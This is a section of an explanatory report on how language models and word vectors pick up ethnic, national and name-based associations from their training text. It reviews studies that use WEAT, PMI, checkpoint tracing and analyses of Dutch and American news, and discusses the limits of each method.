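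Real models read far more than a name, which changes what they can learn. A word2vec vector records only that "Black" and "killed" occur together. A model that reads the whole sentence can also learn who did the killing, because that helps it predict the next sentence. The rest of the text can also make the name redundant. Once an article has mentioned a burglary and an arrest, the suspect's name does little to help predict the word "police". The name should matter most where the text offers few other clues, as in a counterfactual test that gives the model almost no other information about an invented person.

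The association is stored in the model's parameters, and researchers can partly locate it. Voria, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers*, used a technique that others had developed to locate facts, such as the capital of Ireland. From an existing set of stereotyped sentences, they extracted 1,018 links between a group and a stereotype, including 359 about race or colour and 126 about nationality. They had GPT-4o mini write ten sentences for each link, with the group left blank, and looked for the units inside BERT models that contributed most to filling the blank with that group. Small sets of units accounted for much of the effect. Setting their output to zero markedly weakened the stereotyped associations, with only a mild effect on the models' other abilities. The same method finds both facts and stereotypes, which fits the arithmetic above,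 where a true statement and a skewed choice of stories reduce the penalty in the same way.

Larger models may learn more of the skew in their training text. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared BERT models of several sizes, trained on Wikipedia or on a web corpus, and measured how negative the sentences naming each identity group were in the two corpora. The paper suggests that this difference in tone may explain some of the models' biases and that larger models may pick it up better, but it reports no experiment testing either idea.

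### Rare names and split names

Personal names are harder for language models to learn about than most words because many are rare. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted how often 3,757 American first names appear in reconstructions of four models' training corpora. They assigned each name to the racial group with the most bearers in Tzioumis's mortgage data. The table gives their counts for C4, which Google's T5 model was trained on, and the share of names that T5 and BERT treat as a single token.

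| Group with the most bearers | Median occurrences in C4 | Single token in T5 | Single token in BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 163,014 | 33% | 62% |
| Black men | 125,743 | 22% | 56% |
| Asian men | 66,661 | 20% | 33% |
| White women | 41,710 | 12% | 31% |
| Asian women | 32,257 | 20% | 22% |
| Hispanic men | 30,760 | 12% | 33% |
| Black women | 16,843 | 3% | 8% |
| Hispanic women | 13,149 | 7% | 12% |

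The median white man's name occurs about 12 times as often as the median Hispanic woman's. Frequency varies with gender as well as race, since white women's names are rarer than those of Black or Asian men.

The last two columns depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It has a fixed vocabulary, made up largely of frequent strings, and cuts any other word into pieces. BERT's tokenizer keeps "Nancy" whole, while GPT-2's cuts it into "N" and "ancy". Wolfe and Caliskan found that frequent names were much more likely to stay whole in all four models. Their figures for GPT-2 show 54% of Black women's names staying whole, a slightly higher share than for white men's names, although they write that white men's names rank first in every model.

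Language models adjust the vector for a rare name, such as Latisha, to the surrounding sentence less than they adjust the vector for a common name, such as Taylor. Wolfe and Caliskan took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "Taylor" and replaced the name with each of the others in their study. They then compared each name's vectors across the sentences. The rarer the name, the more alike its vectors were, with rank correlations between frequency and similarity from −0.52 to −0.76 across models and layers. An association that a model learned for a rare name from a few articles may therefore persist in sentences on other subjects.

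Wolfe and Caliskan attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the model had fitted too closely to the few contexts in which the name occurred during training. They based this explanation on a further measurement of how far the network's layers moved a name from its initial vector. In November 2022, Wolfe's *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* reported a bug in the code for this measurement. After correcting it, Wolfe no longer found a significant link between this movement and a name's frequency. The result for the Reddit sentences stands, but overfitting is now only one possible explanation.

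The evidence that rare names also acquire more negative associations is too weak to support a general rule, because only one of eight tests found a strong correlation. In that test, which used 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, the rarer minority names lay closer to unpleasant words in BERT, with a correlation of 0.49 between a name's frequency and its pleasantness. With lists of eight words each, the correlation in BERT was −0.02. The six tests on the other three models gave correlations between −0.14 and 0.23.

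Splitting a name might matter in its own right, because a model has to build the name from fragments that also appear in other words. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tried to separate this effect from that of race. They chose 686 names, with up to 30 for each combination of race, gender and number of fragments, and put them into multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. The right answer never depended on the name. For each name, they recorded how often a BERT model chose a wrong answer that contained a particular word. With "Nichelle" in the question, for instance, the model chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent". They repeated this for 736 words to build a profile of each name.

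An and Rudinger then checked whether a simple sorting rule could tell two sets of names apart by their profiles. If the model treated the names alike, the rule would be right about half the time. For nearly all the pairs of sets they compared, it was right almost every time. The rule separated Black women's names from white women's even when BERT kept both whole, so splitting could not account for that difference. Names of the same race and gender also had different profiles when the tokenizer cut them into different numbers of pieces. The effects were weaker in GPT-2 and in RoBERTa, a later BERT-type model. An and Rudinger did not match the names for frequency, which varies with splitting. Different profiles also don't show that the model treated one set of names worse.

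In the same experiment, An and Rudinger enlarged the set of training questions about sixteenfold, so that names of every race, gender and number of fragments appeared equally often, and trained BERT on the result. The model still treated the names differently. Balancing the questions should have largely removed the effect if they had been its main source, so An and Rudinger concluded that most of it came from pre-training.

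### Names with a famous bearer

A common name can also take on the associations of one person. In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) prompted language models with a first name and examined the next word they predicted. After the single word "Donald", the largest version of GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 71%. The probability rose to 99% after a phrase about a new CNN report, and was still 34% after a sentence introducing Donald as the writer's best friend. Donald was the fifteenth most common male name in the 1990 census, and almost none of the men with that name have the surname Trump. The association depends on how much of the text containing the name is about one man, and the news media had mentioned Donald Trump more than 2.8 million times in the count that Shwartz and colleagues used.

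The effect depended on the kind of text in the corpus. Shwartz and colleagues made two lists, one of people frequently mentioned in US news and one of historical figures. They recorded how often a model's most likely continuation of the first name alone was the famous surname.

| Model | Main training text | People in the news | Historical figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (largest version) | Web pages, including news | 50.7% | 28.1% |
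| TransformerXL | Wikipedia | 14.1% | 35.9% |
| GPT | Fiction | 0.0% | 0.0% |

This is some of the clearest evidence that news text in a training corpus changes what a model learns about names. The models also differed in size and design, so Shwartz and colleagues attribute the gaps only partly to the training text.

The researchers next had each model write 50 continuations of "Donald is a" and of the same phrase with other names, and scored their tone with a sentiment program. In the medium-sized GPT-2, Donald's continuations had a mean negativity of 0.63, compared with 0.35 across all names. In the largest version, Barack's scored 0.51, compared with 0.33 across all names. Fame does not explain every case, because some names without an obvious famous bearer also had high negativity scores. Alice had the highest in the largest GPT-2, at 0.62.

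Shwartz and colleagues studied celebrity rather than ethnicity, and most of their examples are American politicians. But a name such as Barack shows how the two can be linked. Few English-language texts mention any Barack other than the former president, so hostile political coverage of him can give the name negative associations for everyone who has it. If the best-known person with a particular Somali or Chechen name in English-language news were a convicted bomber, the same process would associate that name with bombings.

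### When the associations form

Developers of some open models publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training, which researchers can test in order. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 checkpoints. Many came from OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and from Pythia, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile. The main tests were two paired-sentence benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. In a typical pair, one sentence describes Italy as full of lazy people and the other describes it as full of diligent people. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence.

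In the OLMo 2 model with about one billion parameters, the score rose most steeply within the first 130,000 training steps, or 6.82% of pre-training. After that, the overall score stayed fairly level. A separate run from the same starting point, with checkpoints every 1,000 steps, shows the beginning in more detail. The scores below are for CrowS-Pairs.

| Training steps | Race or colour | Nationality | Religion | All pairs |
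|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.0% | 38.4% | 20.7% | 46.1% |
| 1,000 | 45.3% | 30.1% | 27.0% | 44.3% |
| 5,000 | 53.5% | 40.3% | 40.5% | 54.0% |
| 10,000 | 57.5% | 49.1% | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| 20,000 | 57.1% | 50.9% | 41.4% | 57.7% |

The model scores 20.7% on religion at step 0, before it has learned anything, so features of the sentences other than their meaning, such as length or particular tokens, must shift the score. This makes the rise from the starting point more informative than the distance from 50%. By step 20,000, about 1% of the way through full pre-training, the nationality score has risen 12.5 points. The race score has risen only 4 points, which is about the sampling error with 508 pairs, although it has climbed 12 points from its low at step 1,000.

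*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a much smaller BERT-type model, whose bias rose early and then levelled off while its command of language kept improving. The model was trained on about 100 million words, mainly from speech addressed to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Terms for Black people made up 0.035% of the words and terms for Asians 0.014%. The main sources did not include a newspaper archive, so a model evidently does not need one to acquire stereotypes. However, the bias score combined gender, race and other categories, so its early rise does not show how much of the bias was ethnic.

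Developers usually shuffle the training text, so the first part a model sees is a sample of the whole mixture, and common patterns show up in it almost at once. An early rise in the bias score therefore doesn't mean that the first articles in the corpus have special influence. Yahia and colleagues suggest that stereotypes are among the common patterns and that a model picks them up as it learns to write fluently. In their data, the CrowS-Pairs score rose and fell with the model's skill at predicting the last word of a passage, with a correlation of 0.90 across 40 pre-training checkpoints. This correlation adds little support, because two quantities that both climb early and then flatten will correlate highly whether or not they are connected.

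### Corpus counts and model preferences

Yahia and colleagues made a more telling comparison by using PMI to predict which stereotypes a model would favour. For the sentences about Italy, they computed

ΔPMI = PMI("Italy", "lazy") − PMI("Italy", "diligent")

A positive ΔPMI means that the corpus links Italy more strongly with "lazy". They counted a co-occurrence whenever the two words appeared within 40 words of each other, and added 1 to each count to avoid zeros. For OLMo 2, they used a random sample of the web text in its corpus, and for Pythia, the roughly 21 billion tokens from its first 10,000 training steps. They then tested whether the model preferred the stereotype more strongly for pairs with a higher ΔPMI.

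A plain correlation would mix this up with word frequency. If "lazy" is simply a commoner word than "diligent", a model may favour it whatever the country, and frequency also affects the PMI estimate. Yahia and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which removes the influence of other variables first. They used four: the frequency of the words that the two sentences share, the sum and the difference of the frequencies of the words that differ, and the difference in sentence length. The calculation runs as follows:

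1. Replace every value of ΔPMI, of the model's preference and of the four other variables with its rank among all the pairs.
2. Predict the rank of ΔPMI from the ranks of the four variables, and keep the part that the prediction misses.
3. Do the same for the model's preference.
4. Correlate the two leftover parts.

A positive correlation means that the corpus and the model lean the same way to a degree not explained by frequency and length, at least as this calculation captures them. There was no correlation before training. From step 2,000 onwards, it was positive and statistically significant in both models and on both benchmarks, and in OLMo 2 it persisted through post-training. It was also positive for most types of bias individually, so no single type produced the overall figure.

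This is stronger evidence than a bias score alone that the model learned the association from its corpus, but it does not prove cause. The four variables do not cover every possible alternative explanation. A corpus in which "Italy" often appears near "lazy" probably also contains jokes, film plots and paraphrases that convey the stereotype without either word, and the model may have learned it from those rather than from the co-occurrences that PMI measures. Yahia and colleagues did not remove the co-occurrences and retrain the model to see whether its preference changed, although they did compare models trained on 25 data recipes, which is closer to an experiment. Their PMI counts also pool all the web text in the sample, so they cannot separate the contribution of newspapers from that of forums.

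In an experiment on gender bias, Trhlik and colleagues added to the small corpus a copy of every sentence containing a gendered word, with the gender reversed, and trained a model from scratch. This model acquired clearly less bias than the original. A model trained with the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences showed only a small reduction, so the extra text was not the main reason. The experiment is causal evidence that co-occurrences in the corpus shape a model's bias, but it does not show that ethnic associations in news do so.

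### Associations after post-training

Post-training changed these preferences little in the three small models that Yahia and colleagues compared before and after it: OLMo 2 1B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. On StereoSet, the preference for racial stereotypes fell slightly in all three. The preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 8.9% in Llama.

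They also examined where in the network the preference arises. They added random noise to the vector of the group word, so that "Italy", for instance, no longer had its usual effect. Then they restored the original internal values one position and layer at a time and measured how much of the preference returned. The positions and layers that mattered were much the same before and after post-training. Copying values from the pre-trained model into the post-trained one restored the preference about as well as using the post-trained model's own values, and copying in the other direction also worked. Post-training seems to have left the mechanism behind the association largely unchanged.

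These tests measure the probability a model assigns to given sentences, not what a chatbot writes when someone asks it about Italians. Post-training can teach a model to decline a question or choose neutral wording while hardly changing the underlying probabilities. Yahia and colleagues also tried a question-answering test, but the smaller models favoured particular answer letters regardless of content, which made their scores hard to interpret. The models in the tracing experiments were also tiny by 2026 standards, and the largest in the study had 13 billion parameters.

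### Whether models copy or amplify the skew

If 20% of the passages that follow B's name in the corpus concern crime, a model that predicted the corpus perfectly would give crime a 20% probability after that name. About a fifth of a large number of randomly sampled continuations would then concern crime. A model amplifies bias when its output is more skewed than the text it was trained on.

In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared how gender is associated with occupation in Dolma, a public corpus, and in OLMo 7B, the model trained on it. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved up to 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words that shared a sentence with the occupation. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations, and the highest share was 84.8%, for "homemaker". They then had the model and two post-trained versions of it write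 more than three million short texts from openings such as a description of a nurse's or engineer's typical day, and noted the gender of the person described.

The shares in the base model's texts correlated strongly with those in Dolma, which is evidence of copying. Women were slightly rarer in the output than in the corpus, which Thaler and colleagues call amplification. They measure it as the average difference in women's share across all occupations, which can show a general drift towards men but not that each stereotype grew stronger. For example, a drop in women's share of homemakers would add to the drift even though it weakens a stereotype.

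The post-trained versions wrote about women more often but kept the stereotyped pattern of who does which job. This differs somewhat from the result of Yahia and colleagues, who found almost no change, but their study measured preferences between fixed sentences rather than the gender of people in generated text. Thaler and colleagues also had to give the base model unfinished statements and the post-trained models questions, and this change of format may account for some of the improvement.

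The method of choosing words can amplify a skew even when the model's probabilities match the corpus exactly. In Shwartz and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 34% after the sentence about a best friend called Donald. A program that draws words at random according to these probabilities would write "Trump" about a third of the time, while one that always picks the most likely word would write it every time. Many programs fall in between, using a setting called temperature to favour likely words without excluding the others. At a temperature of 0.7, a choice between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40% becomes roughly 64% to 36%. Thaler and colleagues tried that temperature and three other settings, all of which kept some randomness, and found little effect on the base model's gender shares.

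It is uncertain whether the slight amplification for gender carries over to ethnic names, which are rarer and which tokenizers often split into pieces. The PMI correlation found by Yahia and colleagues covers pairs about race and nationality. But it compares only the order of the pairs, which would stay the same if a model doubled or halved the strength of every preference in its corpus.

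## Measuring associations in word vectors

Word vectors are the simplest place to measure an association, because each word has one fixed list of numbers. A researcher doesn't have to prompt a model or read its output, and can simply compare the vector for a name with the vectors for other words. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

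cos(**w**, **a**) = **w**·**a** / ( |**w**| · |**a**| )

The cosine similarity of two word vectors runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. If "Jamal" and "prison" had a cosine of 0.15, nobody could tell from that number alone whether it was high for a name. Most tests therefore measure the cosines between several names and several words and compare them.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

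Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they pair words. Most people are quicker to pair flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the reverse, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of association. WEAT uses the cosine similarity between word vectors in place of speed.

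The test needs four lists: two equally long lists of names, *X* and *Y*, and two lists of attribute words, *A* and *B*, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each name *w* gets an association score:

*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean of cos(**w**, **a**) over *A* − mean of cos(**w**, **b**) over *B*

A positive score means that the name is closer to the pleasant words. The test statistic *S* is the sum of the scores in *X* minus the sum of the scores in *Y*. The effect size *d* expresses the gap between the two lists in standard deviations:

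*d* = ( mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y* ) / standard deviation of *s* over all the names

Suppose that *X* contains Emily and Greg, with invented scores of 0.10 and 0.06, and *Y* contains Lakisha and Jamal, with −0.02 and −0.06. The means are 0.08 and −0.04, so the gap is 0.12. Dividing this by the sample standard deviation of the four scores, 0.073, gives an effect size of about 1.64. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, gives the maximum effect size as 2.0. With four names and the sample standard deviation, the maximum is 1.73.

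A permutation test then estimates how easily such a gap could arise by luck. It divides the same names into two equal lists in every possible way and counts how often *S* is at least as large as the real value. Four names allow six splits:

| Names in *X* | Names in *Y* | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| Emily, Greg | Lakisha, Jamal | 0.24 |
| Emily, Lakisha | Greg, Jamal | 0.08 |
| Emily, Jamal | Greg, Lakisha | 0 |
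| Greg, Lakisha | Emily, Jamal | 0 |
| Greg, Jamal | Emily, Lakisha | −0.08 |
| Lakisha, Jamal | Emily, Greg | −0.24 |

Only the real split reaches 0.24, so the one-sided *p*-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. This is the lowest possible value with two names per list, because the real split always counts as one of the six. (The formula in the paper counts only splits with a strictly larger *S*, which would give an impossible *p*-value of zero here, but the accompanying text includes ties.) With three names per list, there are 20 splits and the minimum is 0.05. With four, there are 70 splits and the minimum is 0.014. A test with only a few names can therefore have a very large effect size without being statistically significant.

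The effect size also does not show how large the underlying differences are. If all four scores were a tenth as large, *d* would still be 1.64. It would also stay the same if every score rose by 0.20, although all four names would then be closer to the pleasant words. WEAT measures how cleanly two lists of names separate, so a high value can come from a small difference in the text. Caliskan and colleagues point out that the "subjects" of their tests are words, so a low *p*-value does not indicate how many writers shared a prejudice.

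### Black and white names in web text and news

Caliskan and colleagues took their first set of names from the 1998 psychology experiment whose list later researchers often borrowed. The list had 50 Black names, but 18 were too rare in the web corpus, so they dropped those and removed 18 white names at random to keep the two groups equal in size. They also used the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment. Their main vectors were trained with GloVe on 840 billion tokens of the web corpus, Common Crawl. As a check, they repeated every test on the word2vec vectors from Google News. A positive effect size in the table means that the white names were closer to the pleasant words.

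| Names | Attribute words | Web text | Google News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 experiment | 25 pleasant, 25 unpleasant | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Résumé experiment | 25 pleasant, 25 unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| Résumé experiment | 8 pleasant, 8 unpleasant | 1.28 | 0.72 |

All six results were statistically significant. The Google News figures are more useful for this report because those vectors were trained only on news. They show that news text alone is enough to produce the association. The figures for web text are higher, so the results don't show that news produces a stronger association than other text.

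This does not show that news is less biased than the web, because the two sets of vectors came from different programs and the Google News corpus is about an eighth the size of the web corpus. Caliskan and colleagues warn that many of the names are infrequent in Google News, which makes their vectors noisy. Noise raises the standard deviation of the association scores, which lowers the effect size even if the average gap stays the same. Flowers and insects, which are less affected by this problem, had effect sizes of 1.50 on the web and 1.54 in Google News.

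The choice of unpleasant words also affects the measured association. The longer list includes "murder", "assault", "jail", "bomb", "kill" and "poverty", all common subjects of news reports. The shorter one consists mainly of general terms such as "awful", "nasty" and "failure". With the résumé names, switching to the shorter list lowered the effect size by 0.52 in the Google News vectors and by 0.22 in the web vectors. The larger drop in news is consistent with crime reporting contributing much of the association there, but the lists also differ in length and in their pleasant words, so the comparison is only suggestive.

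### A search without preset word lists

WEAT can find only the associations that a researcher thinks of testing. An American might not think of caste, for example, and would then miss a bias against certain Indian surnames. Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, designed a program that chooses both the names and the words itself:

1. Take common first names from US birth records, and drop those, such as "May" and "Virginia", whose vectors mostly reflect another meaning.
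2. Sort the names into 12 groups by the similarity of their vectors, without any information about race or sex.
3. Sort the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words and phrases into 64 topics in the same way.
4. Within each topic, assign every word to the nearest group of names, and keep the three words most characteristic of each group.
5. Rotate the name vectors at random 10,000 times and repeat the selection. Rotation preserves the distances between names but breaks their alignment with the words, so it shows how strong an association can become by chance.

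On the Google News vectors, the program found 235 statistically significant associations. The groups of names partly corresponded to race, even though the program had no racial data. About 70% of people with the names in one group were Hispanic, and the words associated with that group included "illegal immigrant", "drug trafficking" and "deported". Another group consisted largely of Israeli names, which the researchers say they might not have thought to test. The words associated with it included "intifada" and "settlers", which presumably come from foreign reporting.

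The topic of crime shows more than a plain test of pleasantness could, because several groups had crime words of their own.

| Make-up of the group | Most characteristic crime words |
|---|---|
| 48% Black, 47% white | "grand jury indicted", "degree murder", "violating probation" |
| 32% Black, 59% white | "aggravated robbery", "aggravated assault", "felonious assault" |
| 95% white, mostly younger women | "child endangerment", "vehicular homicide", "unlawful possession" |
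| 83% white, many European names | "absentia", "tax evasion", "falsification" |

The program assigned murder and robbery to the two groups of names with the most Black bearers, and tax evasion to the group with many European names. Part of this pattern follows from the design, because the program assigns each word to only one group. "Aggravated robbery" can therefore be characteristic of one group even if it is nearly as close to another.

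To check whether people would recognise the associations, Swinger and colleagues showed American crowd workers the strongest ones and asked which group of names each set of words would stereotypically go with, from about eight groups on average. For the Google News vectors, the workers' most common choice matched the program's output in 72% of cases, and raters judged 35% of the associations offensive. The corresponding figures were 80% and 38% for one set of web-trained vectors, and 48% and 24% for another. The news-trained vectors fall between the two web-trained sets on both measures, which suggests that the training program and the particular corpus can matter as much as whether the text is news.

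Words other than names also carry these associations. In the Google News vectors, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback", a position in American football, while "cab driver" is closer to "cornerback". A program that used these vectors to compare applicants with jobs could treat men and women, or Black and white people, differently because of their college sports, even with their names removed. Swinger and colleagues looked for parallels of this kind in 2,713 combinations of significant associations and found them in 99%.

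The program also misses groups whose first names are not distinctive. It found no distinct Asian American group until the researchers used surnames, which produced a group containing Yu, Feng and Nakamura.

### A sentiment score for national origins

WEAT compares two groups at a time, which is awkward for a list of nationalities. Sweeney and Najafian (2019), in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, replaced the comparison of cosines with a simple classifier. They trained it on a standard list of positive and negative words to estimate, from a word's vector, the probability that the word was negative. They then gave it the vectors for terms such as "Mexican", "Russian" and "Scottish". None of these terms is positive or negative in itself, so any difference between them must come from the vectors or the classifier.

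Their score, called Relative Negative Sentiment Bias, first divides each term's probability by the sum for all *t* terms, so that the shares *p* add up to 1. It then measures how far the shares are from being equal:

RNSB = Σ *p* · log( *p* · *t* )

If all the terms have the same probability, every share is 1/*t* and the score is 0. If three nationalities instead have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the score is 0.6 × ln 1.8 + 0.4 × ln 0.6, or about 0.15.

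| Vectors | National origin | Religion |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.6225 | 0.3692 |
| word2vec, trained on Google News | 0.1945 | 0.1026 |
| ConceptNet | 0.0102 | 0.0291 |

ConceptNet combines ordinary word vectors with curated sources of knowledge, and its score for national origin is about a twentieth of that for Google News. The Google News score is less than a third of GloVe's. As with WEAT, Google News and GloVe differ in both training program and corpus, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of news. But the news-trained vectors contain unequal sentiment for nationalities, and nationality terms are much more common than most of the personal names in Caliskan and colleagues' lists.

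A drawback of dividing by the sum is that the score measures inequality between groups but not the general level of hostility. Probabilities of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02 would also give a score of 0.15, although the classifier would be rating all three nationalities as very unlikely to be negative. If it gave every nationality a probability of 0.9, the score would be 0. The score's accuracy also depends on the list of positive and negative words, which Sweeney and Najafian assumed to be free of bias.

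### Larger word lists and mixed results

Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, objected that 50 pleasant and unpleasant words are too few to represent good and bad in general. He tested seven ready-made sets of vectors, three of them trained wholly or partly on news, with 17 lists of positive and negative words, the main one containing 3,623 words. For each pair of groups, such as Christians and Muslims, he subtracted the average vector of one group's terms from that of the other to get an axis between them. He then checked whether the positive words tended to lie towards one end and the negative words towards the other.

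The result for Black first names held up in most of the vector sets, which linked the names with negative words. But associations for ethnic group terms such as "Hispanics" and "Asians" were small and varied in direction. Terms for African Americans were roughly neutral on the main list and very mildly negative on most of the others. The vectors linked Muslims with negative words more than they did Christians, to a mild or moderate degree, and this held for every additional list.

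Whether these vectors seem biased against Black people depends a good deal on whether the researcher tests names or group terms. A study that tests only names will find a stronger bias than one that tests only group terms, and neither result can substitute for the other.

Rozado's results for other groups differ more from earlier findings. In most of the vector sets, positive words were closer to women than to men, a bias against men that none of the 28 earlier papers he reviewed had considered. He also found negative associations for conservatives, old people and the working and middle classes. These findings are compatible with the earlier work on gender. "Programmer" is closer to men in most vector sets, as others had reported, but so are "janitor", "beggar" and "murderer". A group can be associated with both prestigious occupations and negative adjectives, and a single pleasantness score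 shows only the net association.

Rozado raises another problem with all tests of this kind. Lists of negative words include both "sufferer", which describes a victim, and "uncompassionate", which describes a character flaw. Like PMI, a sentiment test therefore does not distinguish violence against a group from violence by it.

The seven sets of vectors came from Google News, Wikipedia, Twitter, the web and mixtures of these, but their results were similar, with an average correlation of 0.77. This suggests that news is not the only source of the associations. But the correlation covers every kind of group that Rozado tested, including rich and poor or beautiful and plain, so agreement on those could hide differences on ethnicity.

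### Word vectors as a way to read newspapers

Researchers can also train word vectors on a newspaper archive to study the newspapers themselves. Because these vectors learn from no other text, the source of an association is clearer than it is in a general-purpose model.

In *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) combined several such archives. For each word, such as an occupation, they measured its distance from the average vector of one group's surnames and subtracted its distance from the average vector of another group's surnames. In the Google News vectors, "housekeeper", "mason" and "janitor" were among the occupations closest to Hispanic surnames, and "professor", "physicist" and "scientist" were among those closest to Asian surnames. "Smith" ranked first for white surnames because it is itself a white surname.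 The method could not cover Black Americans because they share too many surnames with white Americans.

These associations partly follow the labour market. In a comparison with 2010 census data, the Google News scores accounted for 28% of the variation in the Hispanic share of workers across occupations, and 6.5% of the variation in the Asian share. Most of the variation was unexplained, possibly because stereotypes, the selection of stories and noise also affect the scores.

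Garg and colleagues used vectors trained on each decade of a collection of American books and other texts. Around 1910, the adjectives most closely associated with Asian surnames, compared with white ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990 they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive". To check whether these changes reflected real attitudes, the researchers used surveys from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Princeton students had chosen traits for Chinese people. Changes in the students' answers between 1933 and 1969 accounted for 47% of the variation in how the vectors changed, though only a small set of adjectives appeared in both years' surveys.

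Garg and colleagues trained one series of vectors on newspaper text alone, using the *New York Times* for each year from 1988 to 2005. In every year, words related to Islam, such as "mosque", were closer to words like "terror" and "bomb" than words related to Christianity were. The gap widened after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bleich and van der Veen, by contrast, found that the 2001 attacks did not make coverage of Muslims more negative in the long run. The two results are compatible because Garg and colleagues measured only the link with terrorism, up to 2005, while Bleich and van der Veen measured the general tone of articles up to 2015. Coverage that was already negative could have focused more on terrorism without its average tone getting worse.

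In *Clouded reality*, Kroon, Trilling and colleagues (2020) trained word2vec on 3,316,494 articles that five large Dutch newspapers published between 2000 and 2015. They listed the 100 words closest to "Moroccan" and "Moroccans" and the 100 closest to "Belgian" and "Belgians", then marked the negative words by hand. About 30 of the words near the Moroccan terms were negative, including the Dutch for "criminals", "rioters" and "brats", compared with none near the Belgian terms. Belgians appeared mainly among other Europeans and professional cyclists.

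In vectors trained on the popular papers, 40% of the words closest to the Moroccan terms were negative, compared with 13% in vectors trained on the quality papers. A model whose Dutch news came mostly from popular papers would therefore learn more negative associations with Moroccans than one whose Dutch news came from quality papers. The mix of papers in a training corpus depends partly on which publishers block crawlers.

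Kroon and colleagues also combined all the negative words into a list of 63 and counted how many articles about each group contained at least one of them. The share was 19.2% for Moroccans and 5% for Belgians, almost exactly the shares of crime articles for groups B and A in the imaginary archive. The count is not fully independent of the vectors. Because the Belgian terms had no negative neighbours, the list consists of words the researchers had already found near the Moroccan terms, which favours a higher share for Moroccans. But the count confirms that the words occur in the same articles and that the association is more than a by-product of the vectors' geometry.

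Later work on Dutch news found similar associations. *Guilty by association* (2021), which also draws on more than three million news items, found that the press linked minorities with low status and threat. It reports that these portrayals increasingly diverged from minorities' actual progress in integration and attributes them to the way newsrooms work. Loecher's objection to the German crime studies, that newspapers pick unusual events, also applies here. *Who's to fear?*, a study of more than two million articles from 2008 to 2018, found that the nationalities most common among asylum seekers were more strongly linked with sexual threat than ethnic ingroups were.

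*Contextualized word embeddings expose ethnic biases in news* (2024), a short paper, applied word2vec and a BERT-based method to a large corpus of Dutch news. Both methods found ethnic bias, which was considerably stronger in the news corpus than in the BERT-type model itself. This is some of the better evidence that news text can be more skewed than what a general model has learned, but it doesn't show how much a model's bias grows when its developers add such text to the training data. That would take a training experiment.

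Some evidence suggests that readers also notice the associations that word vectors measure. In an experiment in *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* (2025), the contexts in which participants perceived ethnic groups in a text agreed with the word-vector estimates. *Priming effects of emotion based group stigmatization in the news* (Müller et al., 2026) summarises the wider pattern, in which news coverage associates groups from poorer and culturally more distant countries more strongly with negative attributes.

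### The objection from rare names

Word frequency is a problem for all tests that use personal names. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and word vectors tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. A rare name can therefore be closer to negative words even if nobody has written anything bad about people with that name. Since Black names are rarer than white names in most American text, WEAT could record a bias that comes partly from how often the names appear.

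In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions* (2022), van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues tested this with 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained word2vec on a sample from all the areas. For each area, they then continued the training with 500,000 local tweets and ran WEAT with the names Caliskan and colleagues used. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. A higher score should mean that people in the area write about Black people more negatively, so van Loon and colleagues compared the scores with five other measures of racial attitudes and segregation. The table shows the strength of each relationship, where 0 means none.

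| Measure for the area | No controls | Controlling for Black share of population | Controlling for frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Self-reported bias | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Without controls, all five relationships were statistically significant, but three had the wrong sign. Areas where white people expressed more racial resentment had lower WEAT scores. Van Loon and colleagues explain this by the size of the Black population. Where few Black people live, Twitter users write fewer Black names, and this rarity raises the WEAT score. When they controlled for the share of Black names among all the names in the test, none of the five relationships remained significant. They conclude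 that, in these data, WEAT was a noisy measure of how rare Black names are.

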